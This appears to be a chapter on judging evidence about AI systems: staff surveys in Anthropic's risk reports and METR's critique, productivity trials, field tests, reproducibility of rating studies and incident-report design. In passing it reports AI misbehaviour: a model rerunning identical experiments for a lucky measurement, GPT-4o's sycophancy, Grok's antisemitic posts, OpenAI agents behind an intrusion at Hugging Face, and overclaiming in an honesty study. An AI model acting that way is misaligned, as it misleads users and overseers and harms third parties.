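For a claim that risk is very low, the survey's most damaging flaw is that its lowest option covers too wide a range. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. Surveying 1,000 employees would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

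The sample was also small. Even if the 15 people who answered had been chosen at random from technical staff, a result of zero would be consistent with about one in five of all technical staff believing that the model met the threshold. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, who know a model well but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This survey included people from general research and infrastructure roles, some of whom may have known the model less well. METR asked Anthropic to report what access each participant had to the model, and for how long.

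Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision. The most important question was introduced as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could make people understate what the model could do. Nobody tested whether it did, and employees who were worried about safety might have overstated it instead. With a larger sample, Anthropic could give two wordings to random halves of its staff and compare the answers.

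METR was especially sceptical that people could predict what better tools would allow a model to do. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 190 times faster with the standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version. An employee who had used only the standard scaffolding would have had little basis for predicting the larger speedup.

The Risk Report also used the survey to support a much broader claim than the one its participants had considered. The participants judged whether the model could replace an entry-level AI researcher, but the report concluded that automated research in any field posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons research.

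METR also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers. If it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, all 16 employees might correctly say that it couldn't replace a colleague.

### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the Risk Report's evidence. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes.

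The lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research is more informative than silence usually is. Many people were trying to automate their work with the model, and anyone who had succeeded on that scale would have had something remarkable to announce. The same silence is much weaker evidence of whether the model was gradually speeding up research inside a company.

METR published two versions of its review. One covered the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The other assumed that Anthropic would revise the report to state that one person never directly answered and to describe the expected tooling improvements as "modest", as the survey had done. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication, but Anthropic did not redact anything.

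Anthropic was less confident than a reader might infer from "0 of 16". The system card calls the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model. Anthropic also decided to publish the kind of risk assessment that crossing the threshold would have required, so a wrong survey result would matter less.

### What later system cards relied on

For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had before, but it did not hold any this time.

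The first answers to the two surveys were therefore similar, at 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 and at most 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. This is surprising, because Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index. But surveys this small can't reliably detect changes in opinion. Even if the share of staff who thought replacement was likely had doubled from 30% to 60%, the difference between the two samples would have been statistically significant less than half the time.

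Anthropic gave this survey less weight. Its main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic also published examples of what had gone wrong:

- A user who asked for a technical tutorial caught four separate factual errors, although the user had explicitly asked for fact-checking twice.
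- When asked whether an Anthropic service accepts two user messages in a row, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations. A simple test then showed that the service does.
- After improving the speed of a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

A transcript can confirm each of these, whereas OpenAI's testers had only a general impression that GPT-4o was slightly off.

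The examples don't show how often the model fails, though, because Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems. Claude found and summarised them, and people checked the results. Human researchers also make mistakes, so to show that a model can't replace them, Anthropic would need to compare how both perform on the same work. It had taken a step towards this with Opus 4.6, when it examined internal use and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but that entry-level researchers would have found straightforward.

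Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated AI research. But by August 2026, the company was seeing signs that its models were improving faster at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A survey limited to whether a model can replace a colleague could miss this kind of change.

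### Do people know how much a model helps them?

The 16 employees also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If everyone answered and only one person said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%.

Such figures are also ambiguous. The system card for Mythos Preview reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how to interpret it. On one reading, the model was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as many hours without burning out. An employee might instead mean only that the tasks she gives the model take a quarter of the time.

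METR tested self-reports like these in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they thought AI had saved them roughly 20% of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

A developer can see how long a task took with AI, but not how long the same task would have taken without it. Her estimate of the time saved is therefore a causal claim, even though it sounds like a report of her own experience. METR randomly assigned tasks to allow or forbid AI use, so it could compare the average times of the two groups.

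### Why METR's second trial gave no clear answer

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) reported.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
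| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept that risk.

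For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and the other five to 9 hours each, so her total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If she keeps four of the first five tasks out of the trial, the measured total falls from 60 hours to 47, a saving of only 22%, about half the saving across all ten.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI use. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

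METR thinks that the trial probably underestimated the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

The clinic could run into the same problem if it tested whether its assistant saves receptionists time. If receptionists chose which calls to include, they might leave out the tedious ones that the assistant handles best. The clinic could avoid this by randomly choosing days on which everyone works without the assistant, provided that staff can't put off the tedious work until the next day.

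### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. It asked separately about speed and value, because people may use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher could build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it might add little to her project.

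In a separate study that included a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes that staff say they would usually put off. These fixes may be useful, but valuing them by the time they would have taken by hand overstates their worth.

METR's respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x. The medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked the question. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer, but their results differed noticeably.

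One question asked about different years, and the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x may be too high, because the trial found that AI slowed developers down in early 2025. But that estimate came from different people than those in the trial, and it measures value instead of speed.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the seven did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value.

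METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected. Either way, what people had read about AI's effects may have influenced their reports about their own work.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR excluded ten people whose answers were badly inconsistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR recommends that AI companies survey more people, define the gain they want to measure, and ask managers or productivity researchers about the value employees produce.

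### Are today's gains an illusion?

The first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but it didn't show that AI is unhelpful. It tested early-2025 tools on 16 people who already knew their projects well. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and even the early-2025 versions might have helped newcomers to a project more.

Even if people still overestimated the time saved by 40 percentage points, many would be working faster with AI. Someone who says that AI triples her speed is claiming a 67% time saving. If the true saving were 27%, she would still be working about 1.4 times as fast. With the same error, someone who reports a 20% saving would be slower with AI. Nobody knows whether the error is still 40 points, so this calculation is only an illustration and can't be used to correct today's surveys.

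METR notes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments, but that most of the experiments used older AI tools. The difference may therefore come partly from better tools and partly from exaggeration.

### What outside testers can add

Employees of an AI company may use its models in unusual ways, so outsiders' reports can be better evidence of how a product works for other people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects such reports in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In ARIA's field tests, people use an AI application much as they would in ordinary life and report how they perceived it. Annotators separately label what happened in the conversations.

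One of the tasks in ARIA's pilot was to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. A tester who hasn't seen a programme may not realise that a reply has revealed the ending, but an annotator who knows the plot can spot it. The tester is still the better judge of whether the application was confusing or annoying to use.

Suppose annotators find a spoiler in 20 of 100 conversations, and testers are dissatisfied with 20. If these are the same 20 conversations, testers notice the spoilers and dislike them. If only 5 are the same, testers are satisfied with 15 conversations that contain a spoiler and dissatisfied with 15 for some other reason. The two rates average 20% in both cases, so the evaluators should also report how many conversations have both a spoiler and a dissatisfied tester.

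A field test can show whether an application broke a defined rule during the test conversations and how the testers perceived the application. It gives a good estimate of what will happen after release only if the testers resemble future users and ask for similar things. Testers may also be less careful than real users because they don't have to follow the advice they get, such as a meal plan.

### Feedback on models the US government buys

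US federal agencies also collect reports from people who use AI models at work. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on buying large language models. The office told agencies to make sure users have a way to report outputs that violate the guidance's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

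A report that includes the prompt and the reply may be enough to show that an output is false, but a single reply is usually poor evidence of a general ideological bias. An agency could test for this bias by asking the model to do the same task for opposing sides, such as writing the best case for and against a policy, and comparing the results across many topics.

The number of complaints from each side isn't a good measure of bias either. Suppose an agency has 8,000 conservative users and 2,000 liberal users, and 1% of each group complain that a neutral model is biased against them. The agency will receive 80 complaints from conservatives and 20 from liberals, and might wrongly conclude that the model leans left.

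Feedback from officials also does not include the views of the people their work affects. A claimant may never learn that a model's summary of her benefits claim left out part of her medical history. To find out how often this happens, the agency would have to ask claimants to check the summaries of their own cases.

### What affected organisations can observe

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents.

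Similarly, suppose that in one month a pharmacy receives 12 letters from the clinic that give the wrong dose. The pharmacy can prove this by producing the letters, but it can't tell whether the assistant made the mistakes, a doctor introduced them while editing, or someone entered the wrong dose in the patient's record. The clinic can find out only if it has kept the assistant's drafts and a record of later changes.

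The pharmacy also doesn't know how many letters the clinic sent elsewhere or how many mistakes its own staff missed. Its 12 letters are therefore a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how often the dose is wrong.

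## What should a written report contain?

Researchers need good records of a published rating study to find out whether repeating it would give the same result.

### How many rating studies could anyone repeat?

In the ReproHum project, labs in several countries repeat published studies in which people judged computer-generated text. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for suitable studies, which covered two leading publications in the field from 2018 to 2022. The table shows how many papers were left at each stage.

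| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The search found the paper | 177 |
| The study was suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| An author replied to the team's emails | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| The team could establish every detail it needed | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 studies could be repeated from the published information alone. In 59 of the papers the number of raters was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left the job, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files.

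The final 15 papers are 13% of the 116. That figure partly depends on how willing authors were to answer emails, and some who never replied may have complete records.

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. One paper reported that its raters had all done the same number of assessments, but the files showed very different numbers. Other flaws included wrong figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, items that were meant to be in random order but weren't, and a score that relied on one preferred rater instead of an average. Readers of the published papers could not have found most of these flaws, though six experiments are too few to show how common they are.

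The project then changed its approach, and the labs agreed on a sensible substitute for any detail that was still missing. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) list the results for 26 evaluations, each repeated by one or two labs. They measured the spread of scores for the same system as a percentage of the average score. They call a spread of up to about 10% good and one above about 30% poor. By that standard, the spread was good for 8 evaluations, medium for 13 and poor for 5.

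In one study that reproduced poorly, two raters looked for factual errors in definitions written by three systems. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions in the original study, and in 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. The system with the lowest error rate in the original study had the highest in the repeat.

In one of the best cases, raters chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to a third. The original study and both repeats ranked all four systems in the same order, even though the number of raters in the original is still listed as unknown. Missing details don't always matter, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will.

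Studies with more raters and fewer answer options tended to give more similar results. In the two evaluations with the largest spread, raters had to count things in a text, such as redundancies. These patterns may have other causes, because the studies differed in many other ways. The original authors had agreed to help, so a typical study may be harder to reproduce than these were.

### What to write down about a single reply

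A complaint about one reply needs a much shorter record than a rating study, but someone else should still be able to check it.

The reporter should start by copying the exact input and output, along with the earlier messages in the conversation, since those can affect the reply. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model play a text adventure and eventually state whether it had completed its quest. A second model translated the player's messages into moves. When the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the second model recorded that the player had stopped and claimed success with 75% confidence. Anyone who kept only the recorded verdict would have wrongly concluded that the player had made a false claim.

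A report should also give the model, its version, its settings and the software around it. Most users can't see all of these, but a patient can still write "the chat window on the clinic's website, model not shown", which is better than guessing.

The date should include a time and time zone so that the developer can compare the report with its own record of changes. By xAI's account, the change that set off Grok's antisemitic posts happened at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which was about 7 a.m. on 8 July in London. A report dated "8 July" could therefore describe Grok before or after the change, depending on where the user lived.

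The reporter should also say how many times she tried and how often the fault appeared, because a screenshot of one failure looks the same whether she tried once or fifty times. Bronder ran each of four games ten times without changing anything. In one game, the model claimed success five times, declared the quest impossible four times and ran out of moves once, so a reporter who ran it only once could have described the model in any of three ways.

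These numbers also help the investigator. If a fault appears in 30% of attempts, an engineer who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. She needs nine attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The report should say whether its writer saw the reply firsthand. A receptionist may have read it herself, seen a patient's screenshot or heard about it from a colleague, and each step between her and the reply adds a chance that something was lost or changed. She should also disclose any stake in the matter, such as working for the company that supplied the assistant.

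Finally, the writer should list what she did not check. If she leaves the "memory" field blank, a reader can't tell whether memory was off or she never looked. Writing "I don't know whether memory was on" takes a few seconds, and the engineer then knows where to start.

### What does an official form require?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common format for reporting harm involving AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the format's 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory.

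| What the report could contain | Status in the OECD framework |
|---|---|
| Title and description | Mandatory |
| Supporting material | Mandatory |
| Who is submitting the report | Mandatory |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Mandatory |
| Severity and type of harm | Mandatory |
| Date, name and version of the system, steps to reproduce the incident | Optional |
| Settings, number of attempts, what the reporter did not check | No separate criterion |

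In the fourth row, the submitter makes a causal claim by choosing an option such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" or "human error". But they can leave out the date and the version, which an investigator would need to test that claim. Someone who doesn't know the cause can choose "other" and say so, though someone in a hurry may pick the most plausible option.

Unlike a bug report, the framework is meant to help governments compare incidents across countries and see which kinds of system do harm, so they need the severity and type of harm more than the settings. Perset and colleagues also allow each reporting body to make more of the criteria mandatory. If the clinic wanted to use the framework to fix its assistant, it should require the date and version, add a field for the number of attempts, and make the cause optional.

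### One complaint, written twice

A receptionist at the clinic posts this in the staff chat:

> The assistant is lying to patients again. They've obviously put us on something cheaper. People are going to give up on it.

Her manager can't do much with this. He doesn't know which conversation she means, how many earlier cases "again" refers to, or how many people she expects to give up. If he asks the supplier whether it has switched to a cheaper model and the supplier says no, he may decide there is no problem.

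Here is the same complaint with a separate entry for each statement:

| Kind of statement | What she writes | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "At 10:12 on Tuesday 3 March, a patient asked whether we open on Saturdays. The assistant said we open from 9 to 1. We are closed on Saturdays." | Saved conversation; the clinic's current opening hours | 99% |
| Observation | "I asked the same question in ten new conversations that afternoon. Three gave the wrong hours." | All ten conversations saved | 99% |
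| Judgement | "This is a serious fault, because someone could travel here for nothing." | Her own view | Firm |
| Causal claim | "The supplier has moved us to a cheaper model." | She first noticed wrong answers a week after an update. She hasn't checked which model the clinic uses or which pages the assistant searches. | 20% |
| Prediction about others | "At least one in ten patients who get the wrong hours will phone us next time instead." | Two patients told her they would. She hasn't asked anyone else. | 60% |

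The manager can now confirm the fault in a few minutes. Three failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so he knows the fault isn't a rare accident, but he doesn't know how common it is. He asks the supplier to look at the saved conversations. The supplier finds that the assistant's search tool sometimes retrieves an old page that lists Saturday hours.

The receptionist's theory was wrong, but this time it did no harm, because people could investigate what she saw without accepting it. The word "lying" is no longer in the report, since she had no evidence for it. The manager can still ask her what she meant by "again" and look for the earlier conversations.

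Each claim needs its own confidence level, preferably as a number. In Bronder's game, the second model also had to convert the player's words into numbers, and it turned "high" confidence into 0.85 in one game and 0.9 in another. When the player expressed high confidence in one claim, moderate in a second and low in a third, the second model recorded a single figure. A reader of the receptionist's first post would also have to estimate her confidence from her words, and might well give her theory about the model the same weight as the reply she had read.

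Stating confidence as a percentage works less well for judgements. "I am 80% sure that this is serious" could mean that the writer doubts the facts or that she thinks the fault is only fairly serious. It is clearer to say how serious she thinks the fault is and why.

### What to publish about a rating study

A rating study combines many such reports, so a reader also needs to know how the researchers collected and combined them.

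| What to publish | What a reader could otherwise not tell |
|---|---|
| The exact question, instructions and definitions | What the raters thought they were judging |
| Every answer option | Whether raters could express a mild or uncertain view |
| How the researchers found the raters, what they paid them, and what training and expertise the raters had | Whether "experts" were specialists or the researchers' colleagues |
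| What raters could see, and in what order | Whether a model's name or position affected the scores |
| The number of raters, ratings per item and items per rater | How far the result depends on a few people |
| Individual ratings, with a code for each rater | Whether the analysis is correct |
| Everyone and everything left out, and why | Whether the exclusions changed the result |
| First answers beside revised ones | Whether the follow-up changed the result |

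The name of the quality that raters judged can mislead. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines 284 papers in which people rated long texts written by models. The qualities they judged varied greatly from study to study, and "relevance" appeared across many kinds of task. A relevant summary covers the main points of a document, while a relevant reply in a conversation answers the question. Relevance scores from two studies can therefore measure largely different things.

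Answer options can change a result just as much. Bronder first ran four games in which the model playing could end by declaring its quest complete or impossible, and it did so in 38 of 40 runs. After Bronder added a third option, "incomplete", the model chose it in 28 of 40 runs and made one of the two stronger claims in only 7. The two sets of runs took place at different times, so the model or something else may also have changed. Still, a reader who saw only the first result, without the list of options, would probably have thought the model far more overconfident than a reader who saw the second. Anthropic's staff survey had the same kind of problem, because its lowest option covered every chance below 50%.

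#### Keeping the instructions that each rater saw

Bronder's study also shows why researchers should keep the instructions exactly as each rater saw them. Some players that had failed their quest ended by declaring it meaningful anyway. Bronder asked a second human rater and several models to check 28 possible examples of this. The human said yes to 26, while the models said yes to between 15 and 18.

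An audit then found that the human and the model had worked from different text. The human saw the rules in an expert's shorthand beside each passage, with plain-language explanations only on an opening screen. The model had those explanations available throughout. This difference alone does not establish why the human said yes so often.

Bronder tested that explanation by asking the human rater to judge nine of the disputed passages again with the plain-language rules in view. Two of seven "yes" answers changed, as did one of two answers included as a control. The rater spent 2.6 times as long on each passage but did not become clearly stricter. Bronder concludes that the wording had not caused the difference and that this rater was more lenient.

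A test with nine passages and one person can't rule out a smaller effect. The whole study also covers only one constructed game, and an AI model did much of the analysis. But Bronder could find the difference, and test whether it mattered, only because both versions of the instructions had survived. If the paper had reported that "all raters received the same rules", nobody would have had a reason to look for a difference.

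#### Why averages are not enough

Individual ratings let readers catch problems that a summary hides. Bronder's human rater agreed with the main judge on 19 of the 28 passages (68%), yet kappa was −0.13, slightly worse than chance. Either figure alone is misleading. The individual answers show that the rater said yes to nearly everything, so kappa provides very little information about how well the two agreed.

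Participants' individual responses also help when a repeat study gives a different result. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the results of a study that compared the fluency of text from several systems. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one system's text over another's. Without the original participants' individual responses, the team couldn't check whether most of them had been reluctant to choose or only a few.

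Exclusions need the same care. Suppose 20 people rate a reply and 8 of them, or 40%, call it rude. If the researchers then drop four people who failed an attention check, all of whom had called it rude, the figure falls to 4 of 16, or 25%. The exclusions may be reasonable, but readers should see both figures and know whether the researchers chose the rule before they saw the answers. In one of the flawed experiments that Belz and colleagues examined, the researchers checked only some of the raters. They stopped those who failed from continuing but kept their earlier work.

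Revised answers can mislead in a similar way if readers see only the final result, as in Anthropic's Risk Report.

#### Do datasheets help?

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), by Shimorina and Belz, is a standard form for describing a rating study. Each form covers one experiment, which has one design and one set of comparable systems, though raters may judge several qualities in it. Researchers who ran two experiments for the same paper would fill in two forms. Separate forms avoid a common problem in papers, where readers may not be able to tell which raters judged which systems.

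A shorter version of the datasheet may be enough for the clinic. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of its questions, including how the researchers chose the outputs, what training the raters had, what they were shown and how the researchers processed their answers. Researchers can answer most of the datasheet's questions before the study starts, and doing so makes it harder to change the plan quietly after seeing the results.

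An author could answer all 20 datasheet questions without providing the individual ratings, which readers need to check the analysis. A report should therefore include the data and the original instructions along with the datasheet.

Authors can also fill in a datasheet without being clear. Belz and colleagues found that some believed they had given every detail when their descriptions could still be read in several ways. The researchers suggest asking someone outside the study to complete the datasheet from the paper and noting where they get stuck. If even the clinic's manager can't tell from a colleague's notes how many patients rated each reply, the notes are too unclear for an outsider.

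The 2025 ReproNLP report says that authors still don't publish enough for others to repeat their work, even though conferences have introduced reproducibility checklists. Perhaps this is because an author can tick a box without supplying the file. A conference could ask for the files and have someone open them.

### Does a full record expose people?

Patients' conversations with a clinic's AI assistant contain names, illnesses and medicines. Quoting one in full in a report could harm the patient, who may never have agreed to let anyone outside the clinic read it.

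The clinic can often remove the private details and still reproduce the fault. It might replace the patient's name, her age and the dates, and send the altered question to the assistant. If the assistant makes the same mistake, the clinic can share the altered version freely. If it doesn't, one of the changed details may be part of the cause, or the fault may appear only some of the time. The clinic should then keep the original where only a few people can see it, and say in the report that it exists.

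Individual ratings carry a smaller privacy risk. Researchers can replace each rater's name with a code, but a file that lists age, job and town may still identify the only psychiatrist in a small town. They can publish broader categories, or give the full file only to people who agree to protect it.

Reporters may need protection, because an employee who reports a fault in her own company's product could lose her job. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. The OECD framework requires information about the submitter, which helps a reader judge the source but could discourage some people from reporting. Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter what she meant unless the system provides a way to do so, such as a private message box that she opens with a code.

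Secrecy can protect people who made mistakes but harm readers. Belz and colleagues did not name the papers in which they found flaws, because doing so might have damaged the authors' reputations. That was considerate, but anyone who relies on those papers still doesn't know that some of their conclusions may be unreliable.

### Is it too much work?

A long form may produce fewer useful reports than a short one, even if each report is better. For example, if 100 patients completed a one-minute form and the clinic could check 10% of their reports, it would have 10 checkable reports. If only 20 patients completed a ten-minute form and the clinic could check 40% of their reports, it would have 8.

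The OECD faced the same trade-off when it designed the official framework. It started with 88 possible criteria, cut them to 29, and made only seven of those mandatory to keep reporting simple.

Software can fill in much of the report. The clinic's chat window already has the conversation and the time, and its operator can usually find the model version and settings. A "report this reply" button could attach all of these once the patient agrees, so she would only have to explain what was wrong. Bronder's logs, for example, automatically recorded which version of the code produced each run and whether it contained changes not saved to the project's history.

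A researcher running a rating study can save the instructions in seconds just after writing them. Three years later, as the ReproHum team found, she may have changed jobs and the file may no longer exist.

The effort put into a report should also depend on how people will use it. A patient who dislikes the assistant's tone shouldn't have to run ten tests before reporting it. But the clinic should keep the full record if it intends to tell the public that its assistant is safe, or to replace the assistant based on a survey.

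### What about warnings that are still vague?

Some useful warnings are too vague to meet the requirements of a strict report form. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, some of its testers said only that the model felt slightly off. They could not have given steps to reproduce that feeling, and a form that required them might have stopped the testers from mentioning it.

A form can also make people report more certainty than they have. If the receptionist has to choose a cause to submit her report, she will choose one, and later readers may treat her guess as a finding.

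Reporting systems can accept reports before any harm is certain. The OECD framework covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents, in which harm has occurred. But it also requires supporting material, and a tester with only an uneasy feeling would have little to submit.

The clinic could solve this by splitting the form into two stages. The first would have one required field, "What did you notice?", and a button that attaches the conversation. The receptionist could submit "something is off with it this week" without naming a cause, rating the severity or proving anything.

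In the second stage, a colleague would contact her within a few days. He would begin with open questions, because if he asked "Was it flattering people?" she might start to remember flattery. They would look through some conversations together and sort what she said into the four kinds of statement. He would then repeat the request several times and record the result.

Her first sentence should stay in the record unchanged, with the second-stage entries beside it. Otherwise a vague but correct warning could disappear when the follow-up finds nothing. The colleague should also follow up on some reports that the assistant is working well, so that favourable reports can be corrected as well as unfavourable ones.

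The clinic will not have time to follow up every report. It could follow up those that suggest danger first, then a random sample of the rest, and still count the others. If five of eight testers say a new version feels wrong, and only one of eight said so about the previous version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. This evidence is too weak to show that the new version is worse, but it would justify delaying a launch for a few days while someone reads the conversations.

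A two-stage form might have given OpenAI's testers stronger evidence, though it would not have made the company listen to them. If someone had asked each tester for the three conversations that felt most wrong, the team could have read them side by side and might have noticed that the model kept agreeing with people.

The case for two stages is based on reasoning and could be wrong in practice. Staff might send in so many one-line reports that nobody reads them, or the second conversation might feel like an interrogation. The clinic can find out by giving half of its staff the two-stage form and the other half the full form for three months. It should compare how many real faults each group's reports reveal and how many hours the follow-up takes, not how many reports each group submits.
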